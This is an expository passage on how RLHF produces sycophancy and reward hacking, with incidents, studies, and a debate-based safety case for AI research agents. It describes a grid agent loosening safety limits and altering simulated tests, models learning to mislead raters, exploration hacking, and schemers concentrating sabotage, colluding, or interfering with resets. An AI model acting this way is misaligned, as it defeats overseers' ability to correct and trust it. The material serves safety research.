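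One of its examples is a coding agent that runs an energy grid's software. The agent's predicted reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces the outage count, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

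Aouad and colleagues summarize the theorem as showing that catastrophe is highly probable, but it bounds an average, and a low average could also come from a mixture of good and terrible outcomes. The agent in this theorem optimizes without restraint and ends up worse than one that does nothing useful, whereas in *Catastrophic Goodhart* a policy close to the base policy gets an enormous predicted reward and about the same true reward as before.

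The main weakness is the assumption that outcomes are independent, which means that learning about one outcome gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of outcomes, and q then measures how attainable a whole group is. The paper argues that q stays tiny by assuming that outcomes in the same group are equally attainable. That assumption is hard to accept for broad groups. An agent may be unable to produce one exact future in which the grid stays up, yet nearly always able to produce some such future. If q is close to 1, the bound in the example falls to about 2.3 bits and no longer implies that a safe objective is hard to specify.

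In this model, for any positive number of bits, some predicted reward and KL penalty weight give a better result than the best uninformed policy, as long as the uninformed policies aren't all equally good in practice. The theorem doesn't show how to find that weight or how large the improvement is. It also assumes that the designer specifies the predicted reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, so it doesn't cover systems that keep refitting the reward model to new human judgments.

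## When users and raters reward the wrong answers

Refitting a reward model to new human judgments helps only if the judgments are right. Users and raters sometimes prefer a worse answer because it flatters them or because they can't check it. If they do this systematically, collecting more ratings doesn't reveal the error. OpenAI partly attributed a failed ChatGPT update in April 2025 to an error of this kind.

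### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored it for two days and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

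The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

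This explanation is plausible because changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the penalty weight β is 0.25 and a flattering answer and an honest one are equally likely under the base policy. The flattering answer's total reward starts 0.6 lower than the honest one's, and each of three changes raises it by 0.25.

| Changes made | Reward of flattering answer minus honest one | Share of flattering answers |
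|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | 8% |
| One | −0.35 | 20% |
| Two | −0.10 | 40% |
| Three | +0.15 | 65% |

OpenAI's evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good before the release, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

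The A/B test could not have been an independent check, because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well on these metrics for the same reason it earned a high reward in training.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and when it acted, but it inferred the cause and calls its explanation an "early assessment". Neither of its accounts reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, or gives the weights of the signals. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then within days blamed several changes in combination. It said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

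After the incident, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an opt-in early test phase for users. It would still use user feedback, but said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### A fault that OpenAI traced to one reward

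A year later, OpenAI published stronger evidence about a less harmful fault. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. Users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other users.

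OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher. The habit also spread beyond the setting OpenAI had rewarded, as mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5, so outputs from one model had probably passed the habit on to the next.

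OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. The company doesn't explain how it built the reward, so the fault may not have come from human ratings. The incident does show that developers can sometimes find a faulty reward by comparing its scores on matched outputs, if they know which feature to look for.

### How training amplifies a small bias

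Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a bias in human comparisons becomes a stronger bias in the policy. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Let p be the base policy's rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r̂/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. A policy that maximizes predicted reward r̂ under a KL penalty then changes the rate of agreement by

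p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) over all the base policy's answers. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 57 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of 0.3. If the base policy agrees with the user's false belief 20 percent of the time, the trained policy agrees this often:

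| β | Agreement with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

The size of the raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. The effect of weak optimization on agreement depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement to correction. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeing answers to any correction 60 percent of the time, but prefer the tenth, absurd answer only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons, but its average log-odds are −0.095, so very weak optimization makes agreement slightly less common. With β = 1, however, the policy already avoids the absurd answer and favours the other nine, and agreement rises from 20 to 25 percent.

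Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions. They added a user's wrong belief to each question, either as a tentative suggestion or by having the user challenge the model's first answer. They instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n selection made the policy more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not raters, so some of the bias may come from errors in fitting the models.

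They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, as they do with thumbs ratings in a chatbot, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. They didn't test this.

Their proposed correction subtracts λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

In the example with the 57 percent preference, λ is 0.3 and agreement stays at 20 percent. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the corrected policy is closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce. The correction requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues leave a full training experiment to future work.

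### Raters who accept wrong answers

Raters who have no wish to agree can also make mistakes because they lack the time to find an error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, averaging about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. In the other, a different model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

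For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy against a reward model built for that task and another against a general reward model, which was based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they gave a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate raters who check programs with a few simple tests. This reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, higher than the 0.49 for actual correctness.

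The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The table shows the change in approval, in percentage points. The last column covers questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

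| Task and training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The error rate rose for 71, 76 and 90 percent of the evaluators, respectively, and paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test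 that the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the original study's code cut each passage to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward model could judge only how an argument sounded.

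They repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had stayed around 50 percent. When they kept the newer model but shortened and withheld the passages again, accuracy remained near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern therefore goes too far. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or the training with the task-specific reward model.

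*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice and that they withheld the passage deliberately, since real raters can't check a long article for every answer. The original paper doesn't mention shortening the inputs or withholding the passage. The programming results are probably more robust. The code also cut off about a third of those prompts, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

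The human measurements are not in dispute. They are good evidence that training can teach a model to persuade when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but weak evidence of how often ordinary training does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in deployed systems, but they think training on paid raters' judgments is importantly different.

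### Low regret and growing harm

Let b(a) be the rating that people give output a on average, minus its true reward. A learner's regret against any policy π then splits into two parts:

true regret = regret measured by ratings + Σₜ [b(aₜ) − b(π(xₜ))]

The second part is zero if every output has the same b, but it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if people overrate the outputs the learner chooses.

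Suppose an honest answer has a true reward of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.3, but users give a thumbs-up to 70 percent of the honest answers and 80 percent of the flattering ones. A good bandit algorithm that learns from these ratings will end up choosing the flattering answer almost every time. Its regret measured by ratings grows no faster than about √T over T rounds, but its true regret approaches 500,000 over a million rounds. Measured by ratings, it even appears to beat the honest policy by 0.1 per round.

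Random errors average out as ratings accumulate, but here more ratings make the outcome worse. With 10 ratings each, the honest answer gets more thumbs-up than the flattering one about 22 percent of the time. With 100 each, that falls to about 4 percent, and with 1,000 it almost never happens.

The estimator that adds an importance-weighted correction to each prediction has the same problem. It is correct on average for the observed loss regardless of the predictions, so it converges on the users' rating. If the reward model had correctly predicted 0.3 for the flattering answer, the correction would raise the estimate to the users' 0.8. New comparisons of the policy's own outputs don't help either if the same people make them.

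### Modelling a rater who deviates from the ideal

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, build rater error into the training objective. Their ideal rater, or oracle, chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula using the true rewards. The actual rater's probability P of preferring one output to another may differ from the ideal probability P* by at most ρ, for every prompt and every pair of outputs:

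|P(y₁ preferred to y₂) − P*(y₁ preferred to y₂)| ≤ ρ

The errors may follow any pattern within this limit, so the definition covers raters who always favour flattery.

The method starts from SAIL, an earlier algorithm that trains a policy on comparisons of its own outputs without a separate reward model. SAIL treats β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward that policy π implies for output y, and fits these implied rewards to the comparisons. Li and colleagues instead minimize the worst loss that any rater within ρ of the ideal could cause. For a given pair, the loss is linear in the rater's probability P, so the worst rater is always at one end of the allowed range. This gives an exact formula:

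robust loss = SAIL loss + ρ · (average absolute gap between the implied rewards of two outputs)

Suppose the ideal rater prefers one of two outputs 73 percent of the time. Without the penalty, the best-fitting reward gap is 1. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.53, which corresponds to a 63 percent preference. With the same penalty, the best gap is zero if the preference lies between 40 and 60 percent, so the policy learns nothing from that pair.

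This caution becomes a drawback when raters make large errors. Because ρ limits the error on every pair, a serious bias on a few prompts raises ρ for all prompts. The theory also assumes that the ideal preference lies between ρ and 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.25, all ideal preferences are then between 25 and 75 percent, the best gap for every pair is zero, and the base policy minimizes the robust loss.

Li and colleagues guarantee that their algorithm gets close to a point where small changes to the policy barely reduce the robust loss. It needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the tolerance. The guarantee doesn't cover regret or true reward, and since the loss isn't convex, the policy may be far from the best one. The guarantee also assumes log-linear policies and a finite set of outputs.

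The theory also requires estimates that biased raters can't supply. Its range of allowed raters is centred on the ideal one, so the algorithm needs unbiased estimates of the loss under that ideal rater. Centring the range on the actual rater would fix this. The robust loss would then be an upper limit on the loss under the ideal rater, as long as the actual rater is within ρ of the ideal. But the developer would still have to know ρ, which the developer can't work out from the biased raters' comparisons.

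Another approach is to combine ratings from several sources, such as users, experts and AI judges. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows each source to deviate persistently from the ideal preferences. When the deviations are small, pooling the sources should reduce regret. But if all the sources favour confident answers, pooling them makes the estimate more precise without correcting their shared mistake.

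Errors can also be limited to certain prompts. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a lower bound for feedback with a bias of size ε on a fixed group of prompts. Each rating from that group gives only on the order of ε² information for distinguishing situations that call for different behaviour. With a bias of 5 percentage points, a learner would need on the order of 400 ratings from the affected prompts, or 40,000 overall if those prompts make up 1 percent of the total. Optimization that favours the affected prompts widens the resulting gap.

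Some biases may leave a pattern that developers can look for. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for bias caused by changes in the raters' state, which produces a different pattern of correlations than sycophancy does. An audit can show that ratings depend on something they shouldn't, but correcting them still requires better judgments. Proposals such as debate between AI systems are meant to provide those judgments.

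## A safety case that rests on debate and continued training

Debate is meant to help a person judge an answer they can't check alone. One AI system defends the answer, another looks for its flaws, and the person decides which is right. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use debate to argue that a company could safely let an AI agent do research on AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The main danger here is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

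Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, sketch a safety case that combines debate with training that continues throughout deployment. Debate is meant to reward correct answers. Many details of the sketch are hypothetical, and Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Low stakes and a regret bound

The case for continued training comes from an earlier proposal, *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021), which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

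In the formal version, the value of an output is the total utility to expect if the system produces that output now and acts as an aligned system would from then on. Let L be the largest difference in value between two outputs at the same step. The delay is the number of decisions that pass before developers can train on the results of a given one. The goal is that, over T decisions,

shortfall in utility against an aligned system = O(L · delay · √T)

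With L = 1, a delay of 10 and a million decisions, the bound is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, ignoring constants. With a delay of 1,000, the bound falls below L per decision, the largest possible loss, only after more than a million decisions.

To derive the bound, Christiano first splits the shortfall into the loss from each decision. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a total of 100. After the actual system's first output, the expected total is 99, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. It is still 99 after the second output and falls to 96 after the third and last. The losses are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the shortfall of 4.

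Keeping this sum small is an online learning problem. Stochastic gradient descent has regret of order √T if the loss is convex and the comparison is with one fixed model. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the argument is only heuristic for them. Christiano argues that gradient descent's failure to find the best model hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find.

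The bound also requires that the system can't escape correction. If it could seize resources in a few steps, L would be enormous, and if it could block its own retraining, the delay would have no limit. Even when stakes are low, Christiano warns, a situation can deteriorate in a thousand tiny steps if people can't understand any of them.

Finally, the bound assumes a perfect training objective, which gives the exact value of every output. Nobody has one, because the best decision may depend on facts that become known only years later.

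### How debate supplies an objective

Buhl and colleagues use debate in place of the perfect objective. Two models argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model. If the question is too complex to judge as a whole, the debaters repeatedly choose one disputed part and argue about that, so the judge rules only on the last, small part. If every claim rests on five subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, checking every subclaim at the lowest level would take 15,625 rulings, while a debate takes one. The hope is that good debaters foresee how each line of argument would end, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better, although it follows only one path through the possible moves.

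With unlimited computing power, optimal play and cross-examination, debaters could lead a judge with limited time to the right answer on any question in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check. Real debaters have limits, which a dishonest one can exploit with an obfuscated argument, one containing a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. In older forms of debate, a debater who can't identify the flaw loses, so a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force at least a draw.

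Buhl and colleagues had in mind a newer form of debate called prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its conclusion into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability, so the estimator can doubt an argument without finding the flaw. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and the estimator treats them as independent. If it gives each step a probability of 99.5 percent, the whole argument has a probability of only 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the whole argument has a probability of 82 percent, and few judges could tell 99.5 from 99.9.

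The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the outcome. It returns no answer when this assumption fails. That is safe, but the protocol isn't much use if many important questions are unstable.

The experimental evidence for debate is limited. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when the information gap was small or absent. Most experiments used simple forms of debate and questions about long passages.

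Prover-estimator debate was unpublished when the sketch appeared. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda for UK AISI's Alignment Project, cites a 2025 paper on the protocol. The agenda lists testing this kind of protocol on existing language models as an open task, since earlier experiments used methods closer to the original form of debate.

### The four claims

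In the imagined deployment, one copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another copy works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They exclude questions that involve value judgments, and the safety case assumes that the system isn't extremely superhuman.

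A developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system's answers are wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit, ε, during deployment.
4. A system with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

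The evidence for the first claim is weak. Efficient algorithms can find the equilibria of related games small enough to write out as a table, but debate between language models is not such a game. Buhl and colleagues think the main remaining danger is a model that deliberately avoids some strategies, though they call this view mostly a hunch.

Developers can't support the second claim by checking the answers, since debate is meant for answers that people can't check. They would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same results as the complete examination, and then argue that the complete examination would usually be right. That argument may fail for knowledge that rests on experience, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, which is hard to defend by deduction. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. A judge who sees only the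 last subclaim wouldn't notice, and prover-estimator debate doesn't prevent this.

The third claim rests on regret. The system debates every answer and action during deployment, and the developers keep retraining it on the verdicts. If the questions change, or if the model behaved well in training only to avoid correction, this retraining still pushes it towards correct answers.

### A learned judge

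People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so the sketch uses a model to simulate the human judges. This model is effectively a reward model, and its judgments can be wrong because the human judges are mistaken about the truth or because the model mispredicts what they would decide. Collecting more human judgments reduces only the second kind of error.

If the simulated judge's error is at most e on every possible output, learning from its verdicts can increase the loss per decision by as much as 2e, as with Hedge on predicted rewards. The table compares 2e with Christiano's term for L = 1, a delay of 10 and e = 0.02. The figures are illustrative, ignore constants and don't come from Buhl and colleagues.

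| Decisions | Regret with a perfect objective | Added by the judge's errors (2eT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 4,000,000 |

After about 62,500 decisions the judge's errors dominate, and neither more decisions nor faster retraining reduces the loss they add per decision.

In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues also give a bound with a term that is linear in the number of decisions, T. The bound is of order L · delay · √T + L · ε′ · T, where L is the largest possible loss on one decision and ε′ is how often the trained system is wrong. The second term counts every wrong answer as a loss of L, so with L = 1 and ε′ = 0.02 it is 20,000 over a million decisions. Because ε′ is an average over the system's own answers, a limit on it is easier to satisfy than a limit on the judge's error for every output.

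Debate still needs a judge that is accurate on unusual inputs, because the debaters influence what the judge sees. Suppose the judge is wrong about one subclaim in 1,000. A dishonest debater that can choose among 100 subclaims has a 9.5 percent chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. This is reasonable for human judges who make different mistakes each time. But a model that always gives the same verdict on the same text also repeats its mistakes, so a debater that finds one can keep exploiting it.

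To test the human judges, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where the right answer is known. Good results there may not carry over to questions with no known answer. The simulation could also deliberately misrepresent the judges, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Developers might rule this out by showing that the simulation isn't capable of such deception, but it is an open question whether that would work for a sufficiently capable judge model.

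### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids outputs that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't make them more common. UK AISI gives the example of a debater that could find a counterargument to a false claim but doesn't use it, so the debate ends in the wrong conclusion. Exploration hacking can happen even if the reward is correct and every policy that maximizes it is safe.

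A reward model trained only on sampled outputs can't reveal whether a debater is unable to find a counterargument or can find it but never produces it. If two debaters differ only in this way, they produce the same debates and get the same verdicts, so the reward model receives the same training data from both. It might give the counterargument a high score, but only if someone else supplied it.

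SquareCB avoids missing good outputs by giving every candidate some probability, but a developer can't do the same for counterarguments because no one can list them all. If the model produces the crucial counterargument once in a billion debates, a run of a million debates has a 0.1 percent chance of including it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. One proposal is to train a second model, an exploration-predictor, to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. This too replaces missing feedback with a prediction. If the predictor were trained on the suspect model's own attempts, its training data would contain no rewards for the strategies that model avoided.

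Another proposal is to draw many answers from a trusted model and compare the best one with the trained model's answer. If the trusted model's answer earns more reward, the trained model has missed or withheld something. The comparison gives only a lower bound on what the trained model should achieve, so it can't show whether that model is withholding strategies the trusted model would never find. Developers could also keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it wasn't exploration hacking.

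Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee and expect to need new methods that examine the inside of the network. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly, because lost reward, unlike scheming, has a clear definition. But exploration is much less useful if the reward is unreliable, since a model that explores more thoroughly will also find more of a faulty judge's mistakes.

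### Average guarantees and single errors

A regret bound limits the total loss but not how that loss is spread across decisions. With L = 1, a shortfall of 10,000 could come from 10,000 decisions that each do the greatest possible damage. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of the agenda, acknowledges that online training provides only an average-case bound and that "single errors could still occur".

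If a system's total loss so far is 1,000 below its bound, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly, perhaps because the kind of question has changed, and still satisfy the bound. A defender can reply that the average over a long enough sequence will still be good and that the system keeps learning while it fails, but this requires continued feedback. People may give feedback more slowly than the system acts, in which case the developer has to slow the system down or let it act without enough correction.

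Optimists and pessimists can also disagree about limited feedback. The worst-case bandit bound grows with the number of possible outputs, which is astronomical for text. Optimists can reply that demonstrations of good outputs can spare a learner most of the search, that many problems with huge numbers of outputs turn out to be learnable, and that developers can test whether learning works. Pessimists can answer that a successful test doesn't guarantee success on a later, harder task.

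Judging only some of the decisions is a smaller problem. If a random one in 100 decisions gets a verdict, the regret bound rises about tenfold, much as it does for a learner that obtains only one true reward in 100.

The fourth claim of the safety case needs more than good average performance. Buhl and colleagues assume that a scheming agent would use every error to do as much harm as it can. They then argue that effective sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, more than the agent can take in one run.

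Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The expected number of errors is 2, and if errors are independent, 10 or more occur in about one run in 21,000. But a scheming system wouldn't spread its errors at random. Over 1,000 runs, it could make 2,000 errors at the same average rate, sabotaging 200 runs and making no errors in the others. The argument therefore needs a limit on the error rate within each run. Retraining doesn't necessarily provide one, because the errors that remain may be those the judge can't detect.

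Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from building up sabotage across runs. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They also add a checker model that debates the finished paper several times and rejects the paper if any debate goes against it. If the checker misses a false paper 10 percent of the time, independently in each debate, three debates reduce this to 0.1 percent, but repeating the debates doesn't help if they all share a blind spot.

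Harm is possible even when every answer is correct. If eight program designs all meet the specification but one makes a later attack easier, a misaligned system could choose that one every time and still get full reward. UK AISI calls this the exploitable search problem and is looking for methods that force a system to choose at random among acceptable solutions.

### When one mistake is too many

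In a high-stakes setting, both the third and the fourth claims fail. Training can't undo a disaster, and a single error may be enough to cause one. Buhl and colleagues offer some early ideas but are far from confident in them.

One idea is to apply the training process to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. The system would keep the error rate among candidates low and reduce the remaining risk by generating many of them. But if it then takes the candidate that the judge scores highest, this is best-of-n selection, which carries the same risk of overoptimization.

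Another idea is to find the inputs on which a model would behave badly and train on them before deployment. A reliable way to find such inputs would also help against exploration hacking, because it could show that a model answers differently under different circumstances. Buhl and colleagues think it is plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes about more serious errors, so the remaining errors would be unimportant. That would help greatly if true, but a scheming system would have a reason to look for exceptions.

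The system could also be allowed to decline a question and ask for help. A learner that can find out about an action only by trying it can't rule out that an untried action is disastrous, so a supervisor's advice can provide information that safe experimentation can't. However, the system gets no training on the questions it declines. One of the open problems UK AISI lists is how to let a system abstain while the overseer still learns as much as possible and total regret stays bounded.
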